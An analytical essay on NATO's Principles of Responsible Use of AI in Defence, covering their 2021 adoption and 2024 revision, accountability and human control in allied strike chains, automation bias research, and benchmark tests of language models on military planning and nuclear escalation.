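# NATO's Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence

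## What NATO adopted in 2021 and what it revised in 2024

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence are six commitments about how the alliance and its member states develop and use artificial intelligence for military purposes. Defence ministers of NATO's then 30 member countries agreed to them on 21 October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. NATO (2021) presented that strategy as a way to apply AI to defence ethically and within international law. In July 2024 the leaders of NATO's members, by then 32, endorsed a revised strategy that kept all six principles but changed a good deal of the rest.

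In one line each, boiled down from the text that NATO published in 2021, the principles are:

- Lawfulness: forces develop and use AI within national and international law.
- Responsibility and accountability: identifiable people answer for what an AI system does.
- Explainability and traceability: people can understand a system well enough for their purposes, and reviewers can check how it works.
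- Reliability: a system has a defined job, and testers establish that it does that job safely and securely.
- Governability: operators can notice when a system misbehaves, and can disengage it or switch it off.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps against unintended bias in systems and data.

The most important body of law for the lawfulness principle is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate to the military gain, and take precautions when they attack. The reliability principle is based on use cases. A use case is a specified task and setting for which people build, test and approve a system, such as picking out armoured vehicles in drone footage. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks instead of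 one fixed task. Ministers adopted the principles a year before ChatGPT was released.

### Who made the commitment, and what kind it is

NATO's member states, which it calls Allies, own most of the forces and weapons people associate with NATO. They decide by consensus, without a vote, so a text passes only if no government objects. NATO can instruct its own headquarters, commands and agencies, known as the NATO Enterprise, but it mostly has to persuade Allies.

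The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 directs NATO Enterprise bodies to "strive" to apply its principles for digital technology, but only advises and encourages Allies to align with them (NATO, 2026). Alignment becomes mandatory when a country joins the shared networks that NATO uses for political-military consultation and for its own operations. NATO's stated reason is interoperability, the ability of different Allies' forces and systems to work together.

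Allies and NATO jointly made the 2021 commitment on AI. It is a public political commitment that is not legally binding, and no court or penalty enforces it. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares NATO's list with several national and international ones and finds that all of them offer guidance without legal force. Some governments call their principles "ethical" and others "responsible", but he sees little meaning in these labels. He finds no coherent ethical theory behind the word "ethical", and some of the principles seem to him more prudent than ethical.

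NATO applies the principles to all types of AI application and to every stage of a system's life, from development onward. They cover a tool that schedules aircraft maintenance as well as one that proposes targets. In October 2022, NATO confirmed in its plan for autonomous systems that the principles also cover autonomous systems that run on AI. For lethal autonomous weapons, NATO also committed to following a separate set of guiding principles that the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had endorsed in 2019.

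It is less clear how much weight the commitment carries. NATO asks Allies to treat the principles as a "baseline" and notes that some already have principles of their own. It adds that the six principles do not affect or supersede existing national or international obligations and commitments. This means no Ally can cite the principles to loosen a treaty duty, but it also protects existing national policy. An Ally with loose rules on human responsibility, for example, did not have to rewrite them in 2021. The principles are therefore a weaker minimum standard than the word "baseline" suggests.

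Although the principles are non-binding, Liivoja argues that they all have legal relevance, including the five that are separate from lawfulness. International humanitarian law does not require a weapon to be explainable or reliable, but it does require precautions to spare civilians, and a commander can hardly take them with a system whose effects nobody understands. He argues that the five principles can therefore help to interpret existing law, and perhaps to develop it, though in places they go further than the law.

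This account relies on public summaries because NATO does not appear to have released either the 2021 strategy or its 2024 revision in full. NATO published summaries of the original in October 2021 and the revision in 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the full revised document was still unpublished and that the summary was short on detail. The full texts may define terms that the summaries leave open, so outsiders who call the principles vague are criticising only the published version.

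### Where the six came from

The model was American. The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and then, as Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, recounts, made "responsible AI" the framework for its work with allies as well as at home. NATO says only that it drew on Allied approaches and on work in international forums. The resemblance is hard to miss all the same, and Breaking Defense describes the six as strongly reflecting the American five. The British Ministry of Defence followed with five of its own in June 2022. Set side by side, in the grouping that Liivoja uses, the lists look like this:

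| US Defense Department, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| (no separate principle) | Lawfulness | (no separate principle) |
| (no separate principle) | (no separate principle) | Human-centricity |
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
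| Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Governable | Governability | (no separate principle) |

NATO's clearest addition is lawfulness. The United States and Britain do not dispute that military AI must be legal. The British policy paper states that the ministry's use of AI will always comply with the applicable law, but in the main text, not in the list of principles. Liivoja reads NATO's separate heading for lawfulness as making explicit that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use, and that the remaining principles build on the law instead of replacing it.

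NATO changed the American principle "Equitable" to "bias mitigation". The label changed more than the content, since the American principle is also about reducing unintended bias. NATO replaced a word that names fairness as a goal with a task that someone can carry out and document. It kept the concern with discrimination, and the 2021 summary specifically mentions bias based on individual traits such as gender and ethnicity.

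The United Kingdom signed up to NATO's six principles and eight months later published its own list, which divides the subject differently. The British list has no principle of governability and covers human control under responsibility. It also adds human-centricity, which requires the ministry to assess a system's impact, good and bad, on everyone it affects. Liivoja judges that this goes well beyond what IHL and human rights law require. These differences don't breach the 2021 commitment, because NATO's principles are a baseline that allows an Ally to go further and use its own terms. However, a British officer and a NATO official may check the same system against different lists.

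American leadership also meant dependence on American policy. European Allies assumed that the United States would stay within the consensus it had helped to build. According to ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), the second Trump administration has since upset that assumption.

### Why NATO wanted principles at all

Publishing the principles was unusual for NATO. "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot," said David van Weel, then the assistant secretary general in charge of emerging security challenges, when he presented the strategy at a webinar in December 2021. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his first reason for publishing was distrust. People had told him at panel after panel that they did not trust the military with AI, and he thought that NATO had to respond. He appealed to shared values, saying that all 30 Allies subscribe to democratic values and exist to protect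 the societies built on them.

That does little to answer someone worried about a particular targeting system. Van Weel seems to have known this, because he went on to say that principles "need to be verifiable as well". NATO therefore wanted test centres alongside universities, where Allies developing AI together could have it checked against common protocols. He also hoped that if 30 Western democracies asked suppliers to meet the same standards, companies would start to build to them, even if the rest of the world did not sign up.

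He also openly explained why NATO stopped at principles. He favoured regulating military AI, but only once governments knew they could defend themselves within the rules. He gave the example of a swarm of AI-controlled drones heading for a city or its water supply, which he thought only another AI system could stop.

In the 2021 summary, NATO warns that hostile actors may use disinformation to turn Allied publics against military AI, and Allies commit to countering such efforts within the context of the principles. In October 2022, NATO created a review board to help put the principles into practice. The first aim it listed for the board was to build trust with the public, innovators and the people who operate the systems.

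The other main reason was interoperability, which outside analysts had stressed before ministers acted. CEPA's *NATO leadership on ethical AI is key to future interoperability* warned that unless NATO led in aligning ethical principles, members might field AI systems that hindered joint operations. Stanley-Lockman, who later co-wrote the article on the new strategy in NATO's magazine, argued in her CSET paper that aligned policies help forces work together in doctrine, procedures, legal frameworks and technical measures. She thought ethical gaps between allied militaries could endanger political cohesion and the success of a coalition.

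Suppose one Ally's system sends a list of suspected missile launchers to another Ally's headquarters. The receiving officers' rules require them to know how the system was tested, but the sending country has kept no record they can use. The list is useless to them even though the data link works perfectly. In TechInformed's *NATO future conflicts may be won or lost by AI*, Nikos Loutas of NATO said that the principles complement national ones and "enable interoperability". While the principles are only six headings, that is more a hope than a description. Both Allies in the example could sincerely endorse explainability and traceability and still lack an agreed form for the test record, which is why so much of the 2024 revision concerns standards and testing.

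### What changed in 2024

NATO (2024) released the revised strategy on 10 July, during the Washington summit. The published summary names the six principles without redefining them. The wording of the four aims is almost unchanged: to lead by example in responsible use, to speed up adoption, to protect Allied AI and to guard against hostile uses of AI.

The list of desired outcomes grew from six to nine. NATO describes the new list as a mix of updated and added items, but readers cannot tell which are which because the 2021 summary did not list the original six. The nine include an AI-ready workforce, growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance, and a larger part in shaping international norms. The outcome on use cases for the NATO Enterprise requires them to adhere to the principles, while the outcome on building AI into Allies' own forces refers to measurable steps and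 defence planning commitments but not to the principles. Other passages do link Allies to the principles, so the omission proves little, but it fits the division between what NATO can require and what it can only encourage.

Generative AI prompted the revision. NATO now distinguishes narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, from frontier or foundation models, which serve many purposes. It says it is vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Breaking Defense found the optimism striking. The 2024 summary contains a longer and darker passage on disinformation than the 2021 version, but it puts still more emphasis on adoption and doesn't specify what NATO should use generative AI for.

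This fits poorly with the decision to leave the principles unchanged. The reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases", but a general-purpose model is useful largely for purposes nobody defined beforehand. NATO's 2024 summary lists the six principles in one paragraph and describes multi-purpose models in the next, without explaining how the two fit together. The summary gives no reason for keeping the principles as they were, but NATO may have judged them broad enough to cover such models. Revising them would also have required 32 governments to agree on new wording, which alone could explain the decision.

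The revision is firmer on testing. It calls for the main elements of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and works for its intended use. In 2021 NATO wrote that national test centres "could" support its AI ambitions under DIANA, a planned accelerator for defence start-ups. By 2024 the accelerator existed, and NATO wrote that the new landscape "will" use its test centres, a change Breaking Defense pointed out. NATO's *Innovation and technology* lists 182 of these centres and 23 accelerator sites across 28 Allied countries in March 2024. NATO adds that Allied facilities need to be able to determine whether an application complies with the principles. But it concedes, nearly three years after adopting them, that it must first get a better picture of which testers, safety bodies and certification services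 exist and how mature they are.

The 2024 summary does not repeat NATO's 2021 undertaking to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. It refers to a growing range of assessment templates, review processes and other tools, but a template only helps someone make an assessment and does not oblige anyone to make one. NATO has not withdrawn the undertaking and treats the two strategies as standing together, so the undertaking probably still holds, and the templates are probably meant to help fulfil it. It covered only what NATO itself deploys, not the far larger number of systems that Allies field.

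Nothing NATO has published since has changed the principles. Its page on innovation and technology, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the same six and records no new AI strategy after July 2024. NATO's wording about the principles has loosened a little. It wrote in the earlier strategies of AI "in accordance with" them, but in the January 2026 digital strategy it calls for promoting and accelerating the wide use of AI in its digital services "with consideration for" them.

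## Lawfulness, human responsibility and the ability to stop a system

### Lawfulness

The lawfulness principle commits Allies and NATO to keep their AI within the law, both national and international. It mentions IHL and human rights law specifically, each "as applicable". The most important words are "as applicable". On its face, the principle adds no duty, since every Ally already had to obey the law before 2021.

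Human rights law, unlike IHL, protects people against governments in peacetime as well as in war, and covers rights such as those to life and privacy. Governments disagree about how far it applies to their soldiers abroad and in combat. They are also bound by different treaties. Every European Ally is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, while the United States and Canada are not. The United States and Türkiye have never ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on precautions in attack.

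"As applicable" lets all the allies sign the same sentence. It also fits the alliance's tradition of "legal interoperability". *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (Hill, 2020), written just after Hill left his post as NATO's legal adviser, points to this tradition, in which NATO expects each state in an operation to follow the law that applies to it and doesn't impose one common body of law. Suppose a Dutch unit and an American unit at a peacekeeping checkpoint use the same face-matching software. The Dutch unit may have to justify under the European Convention how long it stores the images, while the American unit does not, yet both units comply with the principle. Hill had already warned that national AI strategies shared a vocabulary, but that it was unclear whether states would apply it in the same way to a specific military use.

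States check lawfulness in advance mainly through legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States conducts reviews under its own policy.

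AI makes such reviews harder because retraining can change how a system picks targets after lawyers have examined it. Lawyers may also review a drone but overlook the software that chooses its target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right, and that official definitions should change to match. The treaty's phrase "means or method of warfare" is probably already broad enough to cover such software, but NATO's principle doesn't specify how Allies must interpret it.

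Lawfulness restates duties that Allies already had, so anything new has to come from the other principles. Liivoja thinks the legal relevance of these varies considerably. He sees a strong link between accountability and existing law, because states must already search for and try people accused of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, and must suppress lesser violations by other means, such as administrative inquiries. He sees a much weaker link for human involvement in the use of a weapon. International humanitarian law requires a high level of control over force, but it doesn't specify how far a human must intervene in a weapon's operation. NATO could have helped to fill that gap, but Liivoja doubts that it did, except by making clear that human involvement extends through a system's whole life and isn't limited to the person who fires it.

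### Responsibility and accountability

NATO says that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability" but defines neither responsibility nor accountability. Liivoja uses accountability, the looser term, to mean that an actor may have to explain and justify its conduct to someone else, and responsibility to mean that someone can bear the blame for a breach. If an AI-assisted battery hits an ambulance, the battery's commander may have to account for the strike to an inquiry, whatever the cause. The commander is criminally responsible only if the strike was a serious violation of the law and the commander's own conduct and state of mind meet the legal tests. State responsibility is separate and often easier to establish. It requires conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations.

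That clause deals with the aftermath, while the rest of the principle covers what people do beforehand, which is to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO took this phrase from the American AI principles of 2020. It resembles the test in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition of the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NATO's wording is broader, since it also covers the engineer who chooses the training data. But it is weaker on the point that most worries critics, because it calls for judgment in AI work generally and not specifically in the decision to use force.

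Both phrases depend on the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still found no clear definition. The wording is deliberately loose. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense).

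Liivoja defends this kind of vagueness. The timing and quality of human involvement that the law requires depend on the system and its surroundings, so a more precise sentence might not hold true for all AI systems. A missile interceptor at sea, for example, needs different rules from a drone over a town. Liivoja suggests that perhaps the most anyone can say in general is that people must exercise whatever control and judgment they need to meet their legal obligations. This seems right, but someone still has to decide what human involvement each system requires, and NATO's principle doesn't assign that job to anyone.

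American lawmakers have tried to be more specific. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require autonomous systems to allow for human supervision, intervention or termination and a fail-safe return to manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements mostly concern the machine, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the bill doesn't detail what the human judgment would look like. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September, so the 2023 wording is reliable evidence of American policy only up to then.

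Many campaigners and governments prefer a different phrase, "meaningful human control". A munition that circles an area for half an hour and strikes any enemy radar that switches on shows the difference. A commander who studied the area, limited the targets to radars and set the time has exercised judgment, but if nobody can call the munition back, it is much less clear that anyone controls the attack. Oktenli (2026) notes in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO expert bodies have worked with the idea of meaningful human control, while the United States rejects the phrase.

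Oktenli contrasts Germany with the United States, citing the 2021 German coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to press for an international ban. That coalition has since fallen and a new government took office in May 2025, so the agreement is weak evidence of what Germany accepts today. Even in 2021, the two countries' positions were closer than the contrast suggests. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon hardly operates "entirely without human control" if a commander chooses the area and time window in which it can do so.

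### A strike chain shared by three Allies

Smaller differences can still cause trouble when Allies fight together. Oktenli imagines three Allies whose systems form one strike chain, the sequence from spotting a target to destroying it. Each Ally has a different engagement threshold, the level of human authorisation it requires before a system may use force. The first requires a human to authorise each engagement. The second permits autonomous engagement inside a pre-approved box. The third treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation.

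Suppose the first Ally's radar detects a launcher, an officer from the second Ally has configured the network, and the third Ally's munition strikes within seconds. Oktenli identifies three parties who could be held responsible: the country that owns the munition, the country whose radar supplied the target, and the officer who set the threshold when configuring the network. Nobody has designated any of them in advance. The cautious Ally may discover afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbade. Oktenli accepts that this is not yet a crisis, but thinks faster autonomy on shared networks makes it increasingly foreseeable.

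His worry amounts to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Accountability needs an identified person who could understand what the system was doing and intervene.
2. When allied systems act together at machine speed, there may be no such person.
3. So NATO's call for "clear human responsibility" doesn't tell Allies who answers for the strike.

One reply is that the commander who authorised the system's use is responsible. Gunners can't recall a shell, but we still hold someone responsible for where it lands. Directive 3000.09 likewise places duties on those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as on those who operate it. This is a good reply to the first premise, which demands too much if it requires intervention at the last second. Understanding the system before launch and setting limits on it can be enough.

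But the reply holds only if the commander could foresee roughly what the system would do. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, point to emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which arises from the interaction of a system's parts. They warn of an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility diverge. A chain built from three countries' software has more such interactions than any one commander is likely to have seen tested. The officer who configured the network may also have had no authority over the munition.

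Another reply is that the state is responsible, whether or not anyone can identify a guilty individual. This works for an unlawful strike. More than one state can be responsible, and a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act can be responsible for that help. It works less well for Oktenli's case, because engagement thresholds are often national policy and stricter than international law requires. A strike can breach the first Ally's threshold and still be lawful, in which case no state has committed a wrongful act and the law of state responsibility doesn't apply. NATO's principle also calls for *human* responsibility, which a government's apology or compensation wouldn't provide.

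The third reply is that a coalition has a chain of command, so the commander decides. Oktenli answers that machine-speed autonomy leaves no time for that decision. NATO's targeting doctrine is a phased process built around points at which a commander decides, and autonomous engagement is meant to run faster than that process. He overstates this a little, because a commander can still decide in advance where the system may operate, what it may strike and when someone switches it on. Coalitions also have long experience of members with different rules. In past air campaigns, national officers known as red-card holders could refuse a mission that their government's rules did not allow. No officer can veto a strike that takes two seconds, but governments could use their veto earlier, when they connect their systems.

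So the second premise holds for the final seconds of a strike but not for the whole operation. The argument shows that three governments can each endorse the principle in good faith, connect their systems and still disagree about who is responsible, though it doesn't show that nobody can be.

Oktenli proposes that Allies settle which threshold applies before they field a shared system. Each state would declare its threshold in machine-readable form, and the system would default to the most restrictive one. The system would log which threshold it applied at the moment of action, and Allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises. This would protect a more cautious Ally from unexpectedly becoming complicit in an action its own threshold rules out, and investigators could consult the log rather than rely on memory.

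The default is hard to apply, partly because thresholds can't always be ranked from loose to strict. One Ally might allow autonomous fire at incoming missiles but never at people, while another allows both but only inside a marked zone. The system would have to combine these conditions, and the result could be stricter than any single Ally's policy. Software also can't apply a standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" until someone turns it into definite rules, which governments may not want to share with other Allies.

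Waiting for the authorisation that one member requires could also lead to deaths during a missile salvo. The other members would be tempted to leave that Ally's radar out of the network, which would defeat the purpose of interoperability. An exception for missile defence would help, but Allies would have to agree on what counts as defence, and the third Ally already treats the disputed strike as self-defence. The log records which rule the system applied but not who is accountable for it, so Allies would also need to name an accountable commander alongside each declared threshold.

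NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan of October 2022 touched on this problem. It set the goal that Allies should deploy interoperable "systems of systems" and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". It also aimed for a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, and offered NATO as the forum for consultation. But a level of autonomy describes what a machine can do without help. Allies could agree on that and still disagree about thresholds, which describe what each government permits.

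### Governability

Under the principle of governability, NATO commits to using AI applications according to their intended functions. It also requires suitable interaction between people and machines. People must be able to notice and prevent effects that nobody intended, and to take steps when a system misbehaves. NATO gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of these steps, so an off switch is the obvious way to comply with the last requirement but not the only one.

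No single rule of IHL matches the principle of governability, but Liivoja finds several that support it. The law bans weapons whose effects their users cannot limit, and a system that behaves unexpectedly and that nobody can switch off may fall under that ban. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the expected harm excessive, which is difficult with a system that runs for a long time and cannot be stopped. In places the principle goes beyond the law. For example, a system prone to friendly fire would clearly fail the governability principle but would break no rule of IHL, because none protects a force from its own side.

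NATO's governability principle provides for human intervention when a system shows unintended behaviour, but the law can also require intervention when the system is working as intended. For example, a drone may correctly track the truck its operator selected, and the truck may then park beside a school. The duty to call off the attack comes from international humanitarian law, and so from the lawfulness principle.

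Suppose an enemy jams the drone's control link. The operator can no longer see through its sensors or order it to stop, so human-machine interaction has ended for the time being. Only the drone's own software can detect a problem, and only instructions loaded before take-off can abort the attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the first Directive 3000.09, from 2012, the Pentagon listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failure that could lead to unintended engagements. Jamming is also one of the main reasons for giving drones more autonomy.

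The governability principle is more plausibly read as allowing limits set in advance to replace live control than as requiring a working off switch at every moment. The stricter reading would rule out any drone that finishes its attack after losing contact and any missile that cannot be recalled, which Allies can hardly have intended. The limits could be a small area, a short time, a fixed type of target, and an automatic abort if circumstances change. The 2012 directive set one such limit by barring semi-autonomous drones that lost contact from attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. NATO's principle contains no comparable rule, so one Ally's drone could return home when jammed while another's searched for new targets, and both governments could call their systems governable.

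Even with a perfect link and a working stop button, an operator may almost always accept the machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In March 2003 an American Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an anti-radar missile. The operators shot it down, killing its two crew members. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software.

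Experiments support the same conclusion. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two studies in which more than 500 people took part in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as friend or enemy, then had to classify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their minds. The advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

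In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most prone to automation bias, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make an operator more likely to defer to a machine.

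Neither experiment used trained crews working with a system they knew, so the figures don't carry over directly to a NATO headquarters. But they weaken the assumption that a person who can stop a system will stop it when it is wrong. Liivoja reads Britain's separate principle of human-centricity as covering automation bias even where it causes no unlawful harm. The closest wording in NATO's governability principle is "appropriate human-machine interaction". Allies could put this into practice by testing the operators along with the machine, giving trained crews recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many they reject.

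## Explainability, reliability and bias

### Explainability and traceability

Operators who can stop a system also need a basis for deciding when to do so. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, NATO and its members commit to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through "review methodologies, sources, and procedures". The reviews include verification, assessment and validation, which NATO or an individual Ally can carry out.

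Explainability covers several needs that people often lump together. If software flags a truck in drone footage as a rocket launcher, the analyst at the screen wants to know why. The commander needs to know what the software does well and when it fails, for example in fog or among farm machinery. An investigator who looks into a bad strike six months later needs records of which software version was running, what footage it received, what it reported and who acted on the report. A system can serve one of these needs well and the others badly. A perfect log doesn't explain why the software mistook a truck for a launcher, and a box drawn around the truck's suspicious outline doesn't help the commander predict how the software will perform in fog. Language models can also write convincing explanations that don't reflect how they produced their answers.

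NATO doesn't specify what kind of understanding it means, or whose. Liivoja shows that other lists are a little more definite. The American principles refer to the technology, its development and the way forces operate it, while the British principles refer to systems and their outputs. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States sponsored in 2023, refers to capabilities and limitations.

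Liivoja's argument about precautions also provides a legal standard for how well people must understand a system. Planners of an attack have to understand a weapon's effects on civilians, but soldiers don't legally have to know the physics of projectiles or the medicine of bullet wounds. By that standard, "appropriately understandable" depends on a person's job, and a commander needs to know a system's limits far more than its inner workings. Liivoja thinks no rule of international law strictly requires traceability, though it helps forces to comply and to establish accountability after a mishap. So this principle probably adds most to Allies' existing obligations in record-keeping.

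Even knowledge of a system's limits can be hard to get. For its 2025 study *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) consulted experts who wanted operators to know what data a system learned from, how people labelled it and how the system performed in tests. But according to the study, companies treat their data as a trade secret, and some technical experts doubted that anyone can adequately audit a system based on machine learning. Some government officials told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude most commercial language models, since their developers rarely disclose what they trained on.

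### Seventy-five contexts

If what counts as appropriate depends on the job, someone has to work it out job by job. Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, propose a way to organise that work. Meerveld is a Dutch air force officer and Lindelauf a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy. Their framework sorts military activity along three dimensions:

- the domain: land, sea, air, space or cyberspace
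- the type of operation: offensive or defensive, each either kinetic (using physical force) or non-kinetic, plus service and support
- the phase of conflict: peace, the "grey zone" of hostile acts short of war, or high-intensity warfare

Five domains, five types of operation and three phases give 75 contexts.

Meerveld and Lindelauf illustrate the idea by comparing transparency at sea and in space. Currents, salinity and noise from ships and animals distort the signals that an autonomous underwater vehicle uses to look for mines. The vehicle can only estimate what an object is and often has to act at once, and an error can lead to the loss of a vessel or lives. A satellite follows a predictable orbit, and its operators usually have hours or days to decide whether to dodge a piece of debris. Meerveld and Lindelauf therefore want real-time confidence levels and fail-safes for the underwater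 vehicle, while for the satellite they want calculations that reviewers can trace, and detailed audits before and after a manoeuvre.

The contrast between sea and space is persuasive mostly because the two cases differ in how noisy the data is, how long people have to decide and how serious a mistake would be. Those factors can also vary widely within one domain. Data from a vehicle mapping the seabed in peacetime can wait for an analyst, while a satellite's warning of a missile launch can't wait for days. The operation type and the phase of conflict capture some of this variation, but a developer might do better to ask about time, data and consequences directly.

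The framework does not yet supply the requirements either. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), the peer-reviewed article by Meerveld and Lindelauf behind the framework, describes a "normative uncertainty" about what responsible use means in a specific operation. They want planners, engineers, lawyers and ethicists to resolve this through structured discussions of each context and to enter the results in an online repository. They also propose a database of AI failures, like those kept in aviation. Applying six principles to 75 contexts leaves 450 entries to fill. Meerveld and Lindelauf concede that many real missions fall into several contexts at once, and suggest combining the relevant ones.

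In the framework's favour, any one system needs only a few of those entries, and many would probably be alike. A procurement officer could also use the grid to spot a setting that nobody had considered. But an entry is only useful if a system can fail it. A tester can't measure whether a system meets "Transparency must address uncertain data", but can check that "the display shows a confidence level, and objects rated at 90% are mines nine times in ten". Until the repository holds testable entries, the framework only shows where guidance still needs to be written.

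### Reliability and the use case

NATO's reliability principle is closer to something testers can measure. AI applications are to have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and Allies and NATO commit to testing the applications' safety, security and robustness within those use cases for as long as the systems are in service. A robust system keeps working when conditions worsen or an enemy interferes.

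NATO has a good reason to tie tests to a use case, because the same software can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. Suppose a hypothetical classifier screens 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It detects 99% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 civilian ones. A supplier could honestly advertise 99% detection, yet the classifier raises 99 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about one alert in six is right. At a front where half of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the same error rates produce 4,950 correct alerts and 250 false ones, so about 95% of alerts are right. An officer who learned to trust the alerts at the front would be badly wrong to trust them behind the lines, where few vehicles are military.

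Error rates also vary from place to place. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) gives the example of a threat-detection tool trained on rural footage, which may perform poorly in a city.

Liivoja notes that reliability also protects a force's own personnel. Human rights law may require this too, since courts have indicated that a soldier's death may violate the right to life if inadequate equipment contributed to it. He adds that none of the lists he compares, including NATO's, has a separate principle of predictability, although the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed it as a test for acceptable autonomous weapons. He suspects that the drafters saw predictability as part of reliability. But a system can be reliable without being predictable. For example, a classifier with a known error rate is statistically reliable even if nobody can predict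 which vehicles it will misclassify.

### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model?

The use case is also where the principle runs into trouble with the frontier models that NATO acknowledged in 2024. The objection goes like this:

1. Testers measure reliability within a use case.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed use case.
3. So nobody can assure its reliability in the way the principle assumes.

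The natural reply is that an Ally certifies the application, not the model. NATO's wording supports this, since the principles are about "AI applications". Although a language model has no fixed use, a tool built on it can have one, such as summarising intercepted radio messages in a single language. Testers can give that tool messages whose contents they know and count its errors. The second premise is true of the model, but if this reply is right, the principle never required anyone to certify the model.

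*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty AI models on mission analysis, the stage of American military planning in which a staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across all models, the briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that the model had to infer. About 60% of the missed points were left out entirely. Each brief also contained, on average, about four mistakes that the experts had listed in advance as harmful.

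The researchers had no briefs written by human staffs for comparison, so 62% doesn't show that the models plan worse than officers. They also limited briefs to 3,000 words and ran most models at medium reasoning effort. An AI judge graded the briefs, though it agreed with a panel of four trained planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another.

*MA-Bench* partly supports the reply, because it shows that people can define planning as a task and test it. But it also shows why a certificate might give false comfort. A staff officer can check a wrong sentence against the documents, but has to redo much of the analysis to notice a missing one, which removes most of the reason for using the tool. An Ally could limit the tool to collecting stated facts. The models did best at this, but still missed about two in five of those facts.

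Reliability also depends on the supplier. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that one model's content filter cut off every brief the model wrote for one crisis and four out of five for another. An Ally that had certified a planning tool built on that model would have no control over the filter unless its contract provided for it.

Models can also give inconsistent answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested which actions eight models recommended in 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the wording and the country that the model advised. The researchers put each of 9,514 prompts to each model five times, producing about 380,000 answers. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of prompts. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use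 ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. A deployed tool could be more consistent, because newer models have since overtaken several of the eight, and the researchers used a setting that allows random variation and shuffled the answer options each time. Still, running each question only once would have given a misleading picture of the models tested.

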